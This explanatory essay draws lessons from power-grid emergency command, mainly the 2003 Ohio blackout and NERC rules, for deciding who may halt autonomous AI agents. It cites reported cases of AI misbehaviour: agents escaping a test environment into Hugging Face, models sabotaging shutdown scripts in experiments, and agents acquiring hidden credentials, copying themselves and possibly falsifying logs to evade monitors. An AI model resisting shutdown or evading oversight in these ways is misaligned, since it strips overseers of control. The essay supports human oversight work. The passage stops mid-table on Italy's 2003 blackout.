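# Who may halt an autonomous AI agent: lessons from emergency command on power grids

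## What it means to halt an AI agent, and how a power grid is commanded

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. For example, an agent can book a flight, whereas a chatbot only describes how to book one. Because agents act, people sometimes need to stop them, fully or partly. Halting an agent means stopping all its activity. Curtailing it means reducing what it may do, or how fast, while it keeps running. Overriding it means replacing one of its decisions with a person's own.

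Several parties might be able to halt an agent. The developer is the company that trained the model and usually runs it. The deployer is the organisation that put the agent to work for its own purposes. Cloud companies own many of the machines, other firms carry the network traffic, and governments can give orders to some of these parties. It is often unclear which of them should act first, or whether the others would have to obey. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts how agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were.

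Power grid operators have had to solve a version of the same problem. Someone must be able to cut off a city's electricity within minutes, everyone who receives the order must know whether to comply, and someone must answer afterwards for cutting the power or for waiting too long. The comparison has limits, most obviously that an AI agent might try to stay switched on and a transformer does not. Still, grid operators have a detailed system of command, much of it written after large failures, and AI has very little like it.

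### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, the trained software that takes in text and produces text. The model can only write a request to send an email, which an ordinary program then carries out through an email account that the program can access. That access depends on credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services. The model and the program both run on servers, which sit in a building that somebody owns and supplies with power.

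Perez uses "the program" as a convenient simplification. In a working agent, it is usually several pieces of software: an orchestrator that drives the model from step to step, connectors through which the model reaches its tools, and the services at the other end. Agents also vary in how much they do without human approval. Some propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, while others run continuously unless a person overrides them, which makes them harder to stop.

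Suppose the model is told that a shutdown is coming and resists by writing a command that would disable the shutdown script. That command is only text until the program executes it, and the program executes it because somebody gave the program permission to run such commands. Anyone who controls those permissions can revoke the credential, close the account or cut the network connection, and these measures work on the program whatever the model writes next.

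Telling a model to stop is a weak form of control. In experiments that Perez reviews, Schlatter and colleagues ran thirteen models through more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even though their instructions explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that takes priority over a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. Perez cautions that the dilemmas were artificial, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody has a base rate for real use. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless-looking tasks, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for the misaligned motives measured. The experiments show that models can resist shutdown but give little indication of how often they will. That possibility is enough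 reason not to rely on a model's cooperation to halt it.

Perez describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that stops for anybody is also a hazard, so a halt command needs some check on who is giving it.

The argument about the program holds only for the program that one knows about. If an agent has used its permissions to open further accounts, or to start a copy on rented machines, revoking the original credential stops the original and leaves the rest running. A halt also does not undo what the agent has already done. Tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent will go ahead unless someone finds and cancels each one.

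Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?* in *Scientific American*, reports much the same division from Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND. Vermeer thinks a cut-off is probably trivial when defenders know which servers are involved: "You literally unplug a cable." He calls doing it on a global scale almost impossible. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two.

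### Six rungs, from monitoring to the electricity supply

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) arrange the possible responses to loss of control as a ladder, from the mildest to the bluntest. Loss of control means that human oversight fails to constrain an AI system adequately. The paper excludes misuse by a person and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the authorities can order the system's owner to act.

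| Rung | Action | Who controls it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The agent conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily, or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
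| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private firms must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or fit badly |
| 6 | Cut the electricity from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

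The first two rungs already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues point to signs that agents under test may be able to get around monitoring, and to agents that have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about. The third depends on who is running the model. A developer may license a model to another firm that adapts it and runs it on leased machines. The developer then has no means of shutting it down. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so a copy could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those where it could have been trained.

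From one rung to the next, the measures mostly become less precise and more disruptive. Revoking a credential affects one account, while cutting the power to a data centre stops everybody else's work there as well. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that each level also has narrow and broad versions. A network operator can block a single internet address or sever many connections, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. The paper calls whoever has technical control at a level its "intervention owner", who need not be the developer. Before giving an order, an official would have to find out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. At rung 5, with many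 private firms to reach, answering these questions could take up most of the available time.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why someone might have to go as far as rung 6. The developer may refuse to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to. The agent may have turned the system's own credentials and monitoring against its operators. Or people may fail to agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These four are connected, so multiplying their probabilities would understate the risk. A capable agent could bring about all of them by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. Falsified logs are perhaps the worst case, because if the monitoring at rung 1 shows nothing wrong, nobody has a reason to try rung 2.

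Some agents may also move too quickly for any of these measures to stop them. Colgan and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and concede that some seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power at one site probably achieves little.

Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. In many chemical plants, a loss of power or signal similarly moves the process towards a safe state. Such chips would let the authorities stop an AI without its developer's cooperation. But a failure in the messaging system could stop every computer that depended on it, and whoever sent the messages would have enormous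 power. Vermeer worries instead that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because shutting down would lose them money and competitive position.

### How a grid stays in balance

Rung 6 ends at an institution that has emergencies of its own. Storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, although batteries are spreading, so power stations have to generate electricity the moment people use it. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US grid, explains what happens when generation does not match use.

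Grid operators watch frequency to see whether generation matches demand. Alternating current runs at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz, in North America and at 50 hertz in Europe. The frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and drops when generation falls short. It is usually compared to the water level in a tank, with generation flowing in and consumption flowing out. All the generators in an interconnection, a region whose machines turn in step, share the same frequency, so the sudden loss of one large generator in Kentucky can produce a dip from Miami to Toronto.

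Machines respond before human operators do. The heavy spinning turbines resist a change of speed, which gives devices called governors time to respond. The governors adjust the force on each turbine within a fraction of a second. If the frequency still drops very low, relays (devices that measure the current and open a circuit breaker when a reading is abnormal) automatically disconnect blocks of customers. This deliberate disconnection, called load shedding, is meant to keep the rest of the grid running. Without it, large swings in frequency can damage the turbines, and generators that disconnect to avoid damage worsen the shortage.

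A second danger is that the loss of one power line can cause others to fail. Electricity spreads over every available path between generators and customers, and operators generally cannot steer it with valves, as they could water. When a relay disconnects, or "trips", an overloaded line, the current it carried shifts at once to other lines, which heat up and sag, sometimes into trees, and may trip too. Engineers call this a cascade. The relays can black out a region even when each one correctly protects its own equipment. Voltage can also cause trouble. It may collapse if it is too low, and if it is too high, current arcs through the insulation.

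Operators guard against cascades by following the N-1 rule, which means running the system so that it would survive the unexpected loss of its most important single generator or line. After a failure, they have at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could survive the next loss. They are therefore supposed to act on what might happen next, before any customer has noticed a problem.

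Two days in July 1996 suggest the value of load shedding, though they are not a controlled experiment. On July 2, a high-voltage line in Idaho sagged into a tree and tripped, and a relay on a parallel line wrongly tripped that one too. Similar conditions returned on July 3. This time, as voltage around Boise began to collapse, the operator disconnected customers to hold the system together. FERC counts 2 million people affected in 14 US states, Canada and Mexico, treating the two days as one event. On the second day, some people in Boise lost power so that others could keep theirs, and an operator had to make that decision while the voltage was falling.

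### Who commands whom

Power plant operators, of which FERC counts about 1,054, are at the bottom of the American chain of command. Above them, about 174 transmission operators run the high-voltage lines in real time, each in its own area. Alongside them, about 101 balancing authorities keep generation matched to demand within their boundaries. One company may hold more than one of these roles. Local distribution companies run the wires to most homes.

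The reliability coordinator has the highest operating authority over the grid of a wide area. There are sixteen coordinators across the eastern, western and Texas interconnections. Each has a view of its whole area that no single transmission operator has, and the authority to prevent emergencies as well as respond to them. It does this partly by issuing real-time commands called operating instructions. Under the standard *Reliability Coordination*, recipients must carry out these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. The standard comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-governmental body that writes and enforces the industry's rules.

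Government ranks above the coordinator but mostly leaves minute-by-minute decisions to the operators. FERC must approve NERC's standards before they take effect in the United States, though it may not write them itself. Governments can also issue an emergency order, which is a command to a private operator under a special statutory power. Other countries arrange the chain of command differently, often with a single national transmission operator.

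Authority on a grid rises towards the people who can see the most of it, whereas each step past the developer on the AI ladder passes control to somebody who knows less about the agent. At rung 6, control reaches a utility that may know only how much electricity a building draws. Grid operators also share a measure of the grid's condition, its frequency, which is nominally 60 hertz and which anyone can read off a meter. There is no comparable measure for an AI agent, and an agent may be able to corrupt the logs that people would have to rely on instead.

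### Five questions for any emergency stop

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes an institutional problem sound like an engineering one, and divides the power to stop a system into four dimensions: what people can technically stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Perez also asks who is liable when a stop fails or was unwarranted, and under what conditions operation may resume. We can adapt these into five questions that apply to a blackout as well as an AI agent by treating whose knowledge counts as part of the first two.

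1. Who had the authority? The person who sees a hazard is often not the person entitled to act on it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

2. What was the trigger? A trigger is the evidence or event that permits or requires someone to halt a system. It can be a measured threshold, such as a frequency at which relays act, or somebody's judgement that things have gone far enough. Thresholds are quicker and leave less to argue about, provided that someone has found the right thing to measure.

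3. Could the people who received the order carry it out? An order to a developer whose model runs on someone else's machines may be perfectly lawful and achieve nothing. Some stops are also dangerous in themselves. Cutting the power to a chemical reactor at the wrong moment can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

4. Who answers for acting, or for failing to act? In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Anyone present was allowed to press it, and where that is so, Perez notes, it may be impossible afterwards to hold anyone in particular responsible.

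5. Who decides on restart? After a total blackout, operators need "black start" generators, which can start without outside power, and must then reconnect the system in a coordinated way. Restarting an AI agent may take no more than restoring its credentials. That makes it easy to do too early, before anyone has established what went wrong, and Perez finds that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the question.

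## The 2003 North American blackout and the command rules that followed

By 2003 the North American electricity industry already had reliability coordinators, the N-1 rule and operating policies written by NERC. NERC could not punish anyone for ignoring the policies and relied on peer pressure. On August 14 of that year, a blackout that began in northern Ohio spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places in the United States had no power for up to four days, and the blackout cost the country an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

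The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) is the fullest record of that afternoon. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien ordered the inquiry the day after the blackout, and its investigators worked from phone recordings, operators' logs, interviews and computer models of the grid. They traced the blackout to the area around Cleveland and Akron, where FirstEnergy, a group of utilities, ran the lines. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 separately operated areas. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbour to the south, had a different coordinator, PJM.

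### Three trees and a stalled program

| Time | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generator on Lake Erie, trips | FirstEnergy |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | Apparently nobody, for more than an hour |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | AEP, which phones FirstEnergy at 14:32 |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Neither MISO nor, as far as the recordings show, FirstEnergy until after the blackout |
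| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | A tree-trimming crew; MISO sees the resulting overload and phones FirstEnergy |
| 15:39 | The first of sixteen smaller lines begins to fail | Customers, as voltage drops and parts of the Akron area go dark |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good | AEP, which tells FirstEnergy at 15:45 |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins | Everyone, within minutes |

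The first three large lines to fail and stay out of service were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. Each short-circuited against a tree that had grown too tall beneath it. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry.

Each time a line failed, more current moved to the remaining lines. After Harding–Chamberlin failed at 15:05, FirstEnergy's grid could no longer survive the loss of its next most important part, so the N-1 rule gave the company 30 minutes to fix this. Nobody there knew that the 30 minutes had started, and the second line failed with less than four minutes left.

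Sammis–Star tripped for a different reason. Its relay measured low voltage and very high current, the same combination that a short circuit produces, and disconnected a line that was only overloaded. Relays in Ohio and Michigan then disconnected other overloaded lines in the same way. Power that had been flowing north through Ohio surged around the other side of Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, and tripped lines there too. By 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis–Star tripped, at least 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started, which meant that anyone trying to prevent this one had to act before 16:06.

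### Why the control rooms did not know

FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while it was processing one alarm, and new readings piled up behind it until they overflowed. The system had no alarm to signal that this program had failed. When the main server failed at 14:41, the software, including the stalled alarm program, automatically moved to a backup, which failed thirteen minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that every process was running, and considered the job done. The alarms were still frozen, but the computer staff did not ask the control room whether they were working.

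The operators had some hints. While both servers were down, their screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, sometimes took 59 seconds to refresh. Pens on several paper charts drew flat lines because the computer kept sending them the last valid reading. There is no indication that anyone remarked on this. The few charts with their own direct connection kept working all afternoon, but they mainly showed frequency, which the Task Force notes was of little use to the operators. Frequency gave almost no warning because the trouble lay in the voltage and line loadings of one corner of a very large system.

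Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's equipment kept collecting accurate data and sending it to MISO and AEP, so for over an hour both had better information about FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators did.

MISO was badly placed to use it. Its main early-warning tool was a state estimator, a program that combines readings from across a grid into one consistent picture, which a second program uses to test what would happen if another line or generator failed. Shortly after noon the estimator began producing large errors because it had not been updated to show that a certain line was out of service. An analyst fixed this by about 13:00, but he had switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on. MISO discovered the omission at about 14:40. By then another line had failed, in PJM's territory, and the estimator went wrong again. At 15:09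 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that this line was in service. Twenty minutes passed before MISO phoned PJM to check. The tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

When circuit breakers opened on FirstEnergy's lines, MISO received signals that identified the individual breakers, but an operator had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. MISO learned of the Harding–Chamberlin line's failure from its log that evening.

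With its alarms broken, FirstEnergy had only the telephone to warn it of problems. AEP called at 14:32 about the brief failure of Star–South Canton, a line the two companies shared, and called again at 15:19 to say that it had confirmation from the site. FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had received no alarm and so saw no problem. This persuaded AEP's staff to dismiss their own correct instrument readings as a "fluke".

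More calls came from power stations. At about 15:35 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported a spike on the main transformer and said, "I know something ain't right." By 15:46 he warned that the plant was close to shutting down. The tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line short-circuit but named the wrong line, which FirstEnergy's screens showed carrying power normally. At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." There is no sign that he told the colleagues around him at that point. When PJM called at 15:56 to say that Sammis–Star seemed dangerously overloaded, FirstEnergy's operators still believed the trouble was elsewhere, and one of them said, "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

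PJM and FirstEnergy were also using different limits for the Sammis–Star line. FirstEnergy rated it at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of how much power a line carries) in both normal conditions and emergencies. AEP, MISO and PJM used an emergency limit of 1,076. A flow of 1,200 would therefore have exceeded PJM's emergency limit while staying within FirstEnergy's normal limit. The investigators could not establish when or why the ratings had diverged.

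### The 1,500 megawatts that nobody cut

Just before Sammis–Star tripped, voltage at the Star substation had fallen to 90.8% of its proper level, and the line was carrying 120% of its rating. Using a model of the grid, the Task Force's investigators found that if operators had disconnected 1,500 megawatts of demand in the Cleveland–Akron area, the voltage would have risen to 95.9%, just above the minimum they thought safe there, and the load on the line would have fallen to 101% of its rating. They concluded that this could have averted the blackout.

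That is about an eighth of what FirstEnergy's customers were using that afternoon, and about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the affected area. A smaller cut might have been enough earlier. Before 15:41, cutting 500 megawatts would have raised the voltage at Star from 91.7% to 95.6%, and cutting another 500 would have added one more percentage point. Star–South Canton might still have failed, because it was already touching a tree, but Sammis–Star would have held, according to the model.

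These figures come from simulations, and 101% of a rating leaves no margin. The Task Force first writes that load shedding "could have" averted the blackout, but in its recommendations it writes that timely and sufficient shedding "would have" contained it. The case for an early cut does not depend on the exact number, because the other available remedies were weaker. Changing which power stations ran would not have solved the problem alone. AEP and PJM were preparing to cancel 350 megawatts of scheduled power transfers, a procedure that usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. This would hardly have helped, because most of the current was going to FirstEnergy's own customers.

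FirstEnergy's dispatchers had both the authority and the responsibility to disconnect customers under NERC's policies. Nobody gave the order, and for most of the afternoon this was because the dispatchers did not know they had a problem.

At about 15:45, some twenty minutes before the cascade, FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system. The company had written procedures for low voltage and overloaded lines, which included disconnecting customers. Nobody followed them or declared an emergency, and staff were sent to the substations instead. The operators had learned their work on the job, had never been through a major disturbance, and had not practised one on a simulator. All held NERC certificates, but the certificate covered basic operations and very little about emergencies.

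An order to cut demand might also have come too late to carry out. FirstEnergy's plan was designed for electricity shortages, when a utility disconnects neighbourhoods in turn, and it relied on sending people out to work the switches. Operators could open few of the necessary breakers from the control room. It seems doubtful that the company could have cut 1,500 megawatts of demand by 16:05, even if someone had asked at 15:50. NERC later required FirstEnergy to be able to cut that amount, by any method that worked, within ten minutes of an instruction from MISO or its own operator.

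MISO lacked the authority over FirstEnergy that NERC's policies called for, because FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners. The Task Force still concluded that MISO should have issued directives. That is a harsh judgment of an operator who could not see the problem clearly and had reason to wonder whether FirstEnergy would have to obey. By 15:50, AEP and PJM saw the problem more clearly, but they found no practical way to relieve the lines across the boundary between two companies and two coordinators.

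NERC identified seven violations of its policies: four by FirstEnergy, two by MISO, and one by MISO and PJM together. Because the policies were voluntary, NERC could only list the violations.

### A shield for operators who disconnect customers

The eighth of the Task Force's 46 recommendations was a liability shield, a rule protecting people from lawsuits or punishment for emergency action taken under approved rules. The Task Force asked legislatures and regulators to establish that companies and individuals who shed load under approved guidelines cannot be sued for it, and to affirm publicly that shedding load does not mean the operator failed. It argued that operators may hesitate without this assurance.

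Nothing in the record suggests that fear of a lawsuit held anyone back on August 14. The recommendation is meant for a future operator who, unlike those on duty that day, understands what is happening. Suppose that somebody at FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 megawatts at 15:50 and it had worked. Hundreds of thousands of people would have lost power on a hot afternoon, and the only evidence that the cut had prevented a larger blackout would have been a simulation, if anyone had run one. An operator who cuts power can be blamed for the outage and may be unable to prove that it prevented a worse one.

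There are reasonable objections to a broad shield. The customers who lose power did nothing wrong and would have nobody to claim compensation from, and an operator with no fear of the consequences might disconnect too many of them or choose them carelessly. The Task Force partly addressed this by covering only actions taken under guidelines approved beforehand. As a result, an operator facing a situation the guidelines do not cover has to improvise without protection. The recommendation also did not deal with operators who wait too long, since making it safer to act does not make it riskier to do nothing.

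Congress carried out the first recommendation, to make reliability rules mandatory, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. It is less clear what became of the recommendation to protect operators from liability when they shed load. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) assigns it to "authorities in U.S. and Canada", while most neighbouring items name a particular agency such as FERC. The reliability section of the 2005 act provides for penalties against those who break the standards but contains no immunity for those who shed load. Such disputes have still reached court, including in lawsuits over the blackouts that the Texas grid operator ordered in February 2021.

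Mandatory rules give some indirect protection. A distribution company that disconnects customers on a coordinator's instruction can say that federal rules required it to. The person who gave the instruction has a weaker defence, because the rules require a coordinator to act but let it choose what to do.

### The duty to act and the duty to obey

FERC certified NERC for its present role in July 2006 and approved the first mandatory version of the coordinator's standard, IRO-001, in April 2007. The fourth version, which NERC's board adopted in November 2014, has three requirements that fit on a page.

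The first requires the reliability coordinator to address the reliability of its area, either by acting directly or by issuing operating instructions. In the scale of violations that NERC (2015) filed with FERC, a coordinator's failure to act is a "severe" violation, with no milder grades defined. Given MISO's experience in 2003, the important change is that the coordinator's authority no longer depends on whether a utility has signed a contract with it.

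The second requirement is to obey the coordinator's instructions. It binds balancing authorities, power plant operators and distribution companies as well as transmission operators, and the only exceptions are physical impossibility and conflict with safety, equipment or legal requirements. Cost and promises to customers are not valid grounds for refusing. An operator who thinks the coordinator has misread the situation can say so, but must still carry out the instruction unless one of the exceptions applies. A company that refuses must keep a copy of the requirement it relied on, so that an auditor can later check whether the refusal was justified.

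The third is that a company that cannot carry out an instruction must tell the coordinator. The coordinator is counting on a certain number of megawatts, and without that report it would misjudge the state of the grid during an emergency.

Earlier versions of the rule used the term "reliability directive", which the industry associated with emergencies. FERC wanted directives to be mandatory at all times, because an operator may need to change or preserve the state of a line well before anything goes wrong. NERC therefore replaced the term with "operating instruction". In 2003 the companies had no shared understanding of whether the grid was in an emergency. Under the revised rule, nobody has to settle that question before obeying an instruction.

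TOP-001 sets similar rules one level down, for transmission operators. Each operator must act or issue operating instructions to keep its own area reliable. The balancing authorities, power plants and distribution companies in that area must comply, with the same exceptions and the same duty to report when they can't. TOP-001 also requires transmission operators to do two things that FirstEnergy did not do on August 14: assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, and tell their coordinator and affected neighbours when their monitoring tools have been down for 30 minutes or more.

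NERC's *IRO-014-3* requires each coordinator to help another that asks for assistance, if it is able to, with the usual grounds for refusal. IRO-002, another standard in the 2015 filing, requires coordinators to have monitoring systems that do not depend on a single set of equipment, with particular attention to alarms. It also requires them to give the operators on duty the authority to approve planned maintenance of those systems. An analyst can still forget to switch a timer back on after maintenance, but the operator who relies on the program should at least know that someone is working on it.

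### Who speaks, who repeats and what happens automatically

Much of this command system relies on spoken instructions. Under COM-002, a person who receives an operating instruction by phone repeats it back, though not necessarily word for word, and the person who gave it confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the instruction again. If the receiver doesn't respond, the sender has to try something else. The rule guards against mishearing "open" as "close". It would not have helped with AEP's calls in 2003, because FirstEnergy's operators heard them correctly but did not believe them.

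Grid operators must hold a NERC certificate, but they also had to in 2003, so certification alone was not enough. The more useful change was in training. In February 2004, NERC ordered at least five days a year of emergency drills with realistic simulations for everyone who operated or monitored the high-voltage grid in real time. The Task Force also wanted computer staff trained to understand what operators needed from the machines under repair.

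When electricity is short, the reliability coordinator declares one of three levels of energy emergency alert. At level 1, all available generation is in use. At level 2, the utility is reducing demand by milder means, such as appealing to the public and cutting off customers who have agreed to it by contract. At level 3, it is disconnecting ordinary customers or is about to. Neighbours can see from the level what kind of help is needed, and everyone can see how close blackouts are. These alerts would have done little in Ohio in 2003, where there was enough electricity but the lines could not carry it. The Task Force asked for common definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions that would cover any kind of problem, with a statement of who has which powers in each. It included the middle stage because people cannot keep up the highest level of attention indefinitely.

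Automatic load shedding takes over when operators have no time to act. In North America, relays typically start disconnecting customers within a fraction of a second when the frequency falls to a little above 59 hertz, and they disconnect more if it keeps falling. Whitaker (2022), in *NERC Recommends Approaches for Underfrequency Load Shedding Programs*, calls these schemes the power system's last line of defence. They are becoming harder to design because many homes and businesses now have solar panels or other small generators, so a relay that disconnects a neighbourhood also disconnects its generation.

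Fast automatic load shedding helped keep most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces supplied in 2003 after they separated from the collapsing region. This shedding was triggered by low frequency, so it could not have saved Cleveland at 15:50, when the frequency there was still close to normal. The city lacked shedding triggered by low voltage, which some other parts of the continent already had. NERC told its regional councils to study where else it would be worth installing.

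The relays that disconnected power lines were also automatic, and they spread the blackout. The Task Force found that engineers had set the protection for lines, generators and load shedding separately, without trying to make them work together in a cascade. How well an automatic stop works depends on how well the people who set it anticipated the situation in which it will operate.

### One instruction, from the desk to the street

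Suppose a storm brings down one of two lines into a city, leaving the other carrying 115% of its rating. The reliability coordinator's software shows that losing the second line would start a cascade. The coordinator's operator has already asked nearby power plants to change their output, but that has not been enough.

She phones the transmission operator for the city and instructs him to reduce demand in the affected area by 240 megawatts within ten minutes. He repeats the amount, the area and the deadline, and she confirms them. She does not have to declare an emergency first or persuade him that the reduction is necessary. The call is recorded, and the rules require their organisations to keep the recording for 90 days.

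He then phones the distribution company and gives an operating instruction of his own, under TOP-001. The dispatcher there repeats it and opens a list that her company drew up months ago. The list shows feeders, the local lines that carry power from a substation to a few streets or a district, but leaves out those that supply hospitals. If each feeder carries about six megawatts, she needs forty, so she selects the first forty and sends the command. Circuit breakers open at the substations, and the streets lose power.

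Three breakers do not respond. A crew is working beside a fourth, and operating it could injure them. The first three fall under the exception for physical impossibility and the fourth under the exception for safety, so the dispatcher may leave all four alone, but she must report the shortfall. She tells the transmission operator that she is 24 megawatts short, and he tells her to disconnect four more feeders from the list. If she had objected instead that one feeder supplied a factory with an expensive contract, he would have told her to disconnect it anyway.

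The coordinator confirms that the order worked by watching the load on the line fall below its rating, a reading she gets from the grid rather than from the people she instructed. The customers stay disconnected until she is satisfied that the system could survive another failure. The dispatcher then reconnects them in stages, because reconnecting them all at once could overload the line again. After 2003, NERC required FirstEnergy's emergency plan to also include procedures for reconnecting customers once the company had declared the emergency over.

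### A person on duty watching AI agents

A company that runs AI agents day and night might put someone on duty to watch a dashboard that raises an alarm when an agent does something it should not. The first danger is that this person will assume that no alarms means no problems, as FirstEnergy's operators did for almost an hour and a half. Their alarm software had failed by accident, but an agent that could alter its own logs might prevent alarms even when the equipment was working.

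Part of the remedy is easy to implement. The monitoring system can send a test alarm every few minutes, so that a missing alarm warns the watcher that the system may have failed. The watcher also needs a second source of information that the agents cannot write to, such as a cloud provider's record of network traffic. When an outsider calls to report something that the dashboard does not show, the watcher should treat the call as an alarm until somebody has checked it. A watcher could easily dismiss the call, as FirstEnergy did, especially if the caller is a stranger and the dashboard is expensive.

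Whoever monitors an AI agent should also control the monitoring tools. Under the grid rules, operators approve maintenance on their own monitoring systems. In a software company, engineers can often change or pause a monitoring program without telling anyone outside their team, and an agent with an engineer's permissions might be able to do the same.

Grid operators can shed load before they have diagnosed the fault. To cut 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland, the operators needed switches and a rough idea of where the strain was, but they did not need to know about the trees or which line had failed first. An AI company could prepare in the same way by building and regularly testing a means of curtailing a large share of its agents within minutes, for instance by making all their accounts read-only, before anyone knows which agent is responsible. Most of the agents affected would be doing harmless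 work, just as most of Cleveland's customers were only running their air conditioners. The analogy weakens in one respect, because reducing demand in Cleveland is guaranteed to reduce the current on the lines into it, whereas curtailing the agents a company knows about does nothing to a copy running somewhere else.

The same person will face the problem that the operator shield was meant to solve, because when a halt prevents an incident, the only visible result is a list of interrupted jobs. An employer can deal with some of this alone by writing down when the person on duty may halt agents and promising not to punish halts that follow those rules, even if they prove unnecessary. It cannot stop its customers from suing, though it can write terms into their contracts. Everyone involved would also have to use the same thresholds. If the developer treats a thousand unexpected network connections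 as an emergency and the deployer's limit is ten thousand, they will repeat the conversation that PJM and FirstEnergy had about Sammis–Star.

The watcher has little authority outside the company. An employee of a developer can phone a deployer or a cloud provider and ask it to cut an agent off, but generally no equivalent of IRO-001 requires the recipient to comply, give one of a short list of reasons for refusing, or even report that it tried and failed. Some researchers have proposed an AI standards body modeled on the grid's. The grid's grounds for refusal would apply fairly well to AI agents. A hospital or a chemical plant that depends on an agent might have a real safety reason not to stop it at once, but lost revenue would not be a valid reason.

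Speed is the harder problem. In Ohio, operators had about an hour in which their orders could have worked, and after that only relays were fast enough. An agent may leave people much less time, which is a reason for automatic limits on what it can spend, how many accounts it can open or how many machines it can reach. Whoever sets those limits would also have to consider how they interact. If many companies' agents rely on one another's work, a halt at one firm could look like a fault at the next and trigger a halt there too.

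## Blackouts in Italy in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025

On September 28, 2003, six weeks after the Ohio blackout, a tree short-circuited a power line in Switzerland. The Swiss phoned the Italian operator in Rome for help, and it did slightly more than they asked. Within half an hour of the short circuit, nearly all of Italy had still lost power, about 55 million people by Electricity Forum's count.

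Nobody had authority over both control rooms. In Italy, the transmission operator GRTN could give orders to power plants. In Switzerland, seven companies ran the high-voltage lines, and ETRANS, which had one operator on shift that night, coordinated them. UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, set the common rules. The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE, investigated the blackout together. Their *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) describes those rules as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no independent check on compliance.

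### Twenty-four minutes in Switzerland

The times below come from UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Time | Minutes since the first failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 03:01 | 0 | The Mettlen–Lavorgo line trips, and much of its current moves to the Sils–Soazza line |
| 03:08 | 7 | An attempt to reconnect Mettlen–Lavorgo by hand fails |
| 03:11 | 9 | ETRANS phones GRTN and asks it to cut imports by 300 megawatts |
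| 03:17 | 15 | Sils–Soazza reaches the end of the time for which it can safely carry the overload |
| 03:18 | 16 | A Swiss grid company decides to switch off a transformer to relieve the line |
| 03:21 | 19 | GRTN's cut in imports takes effect |
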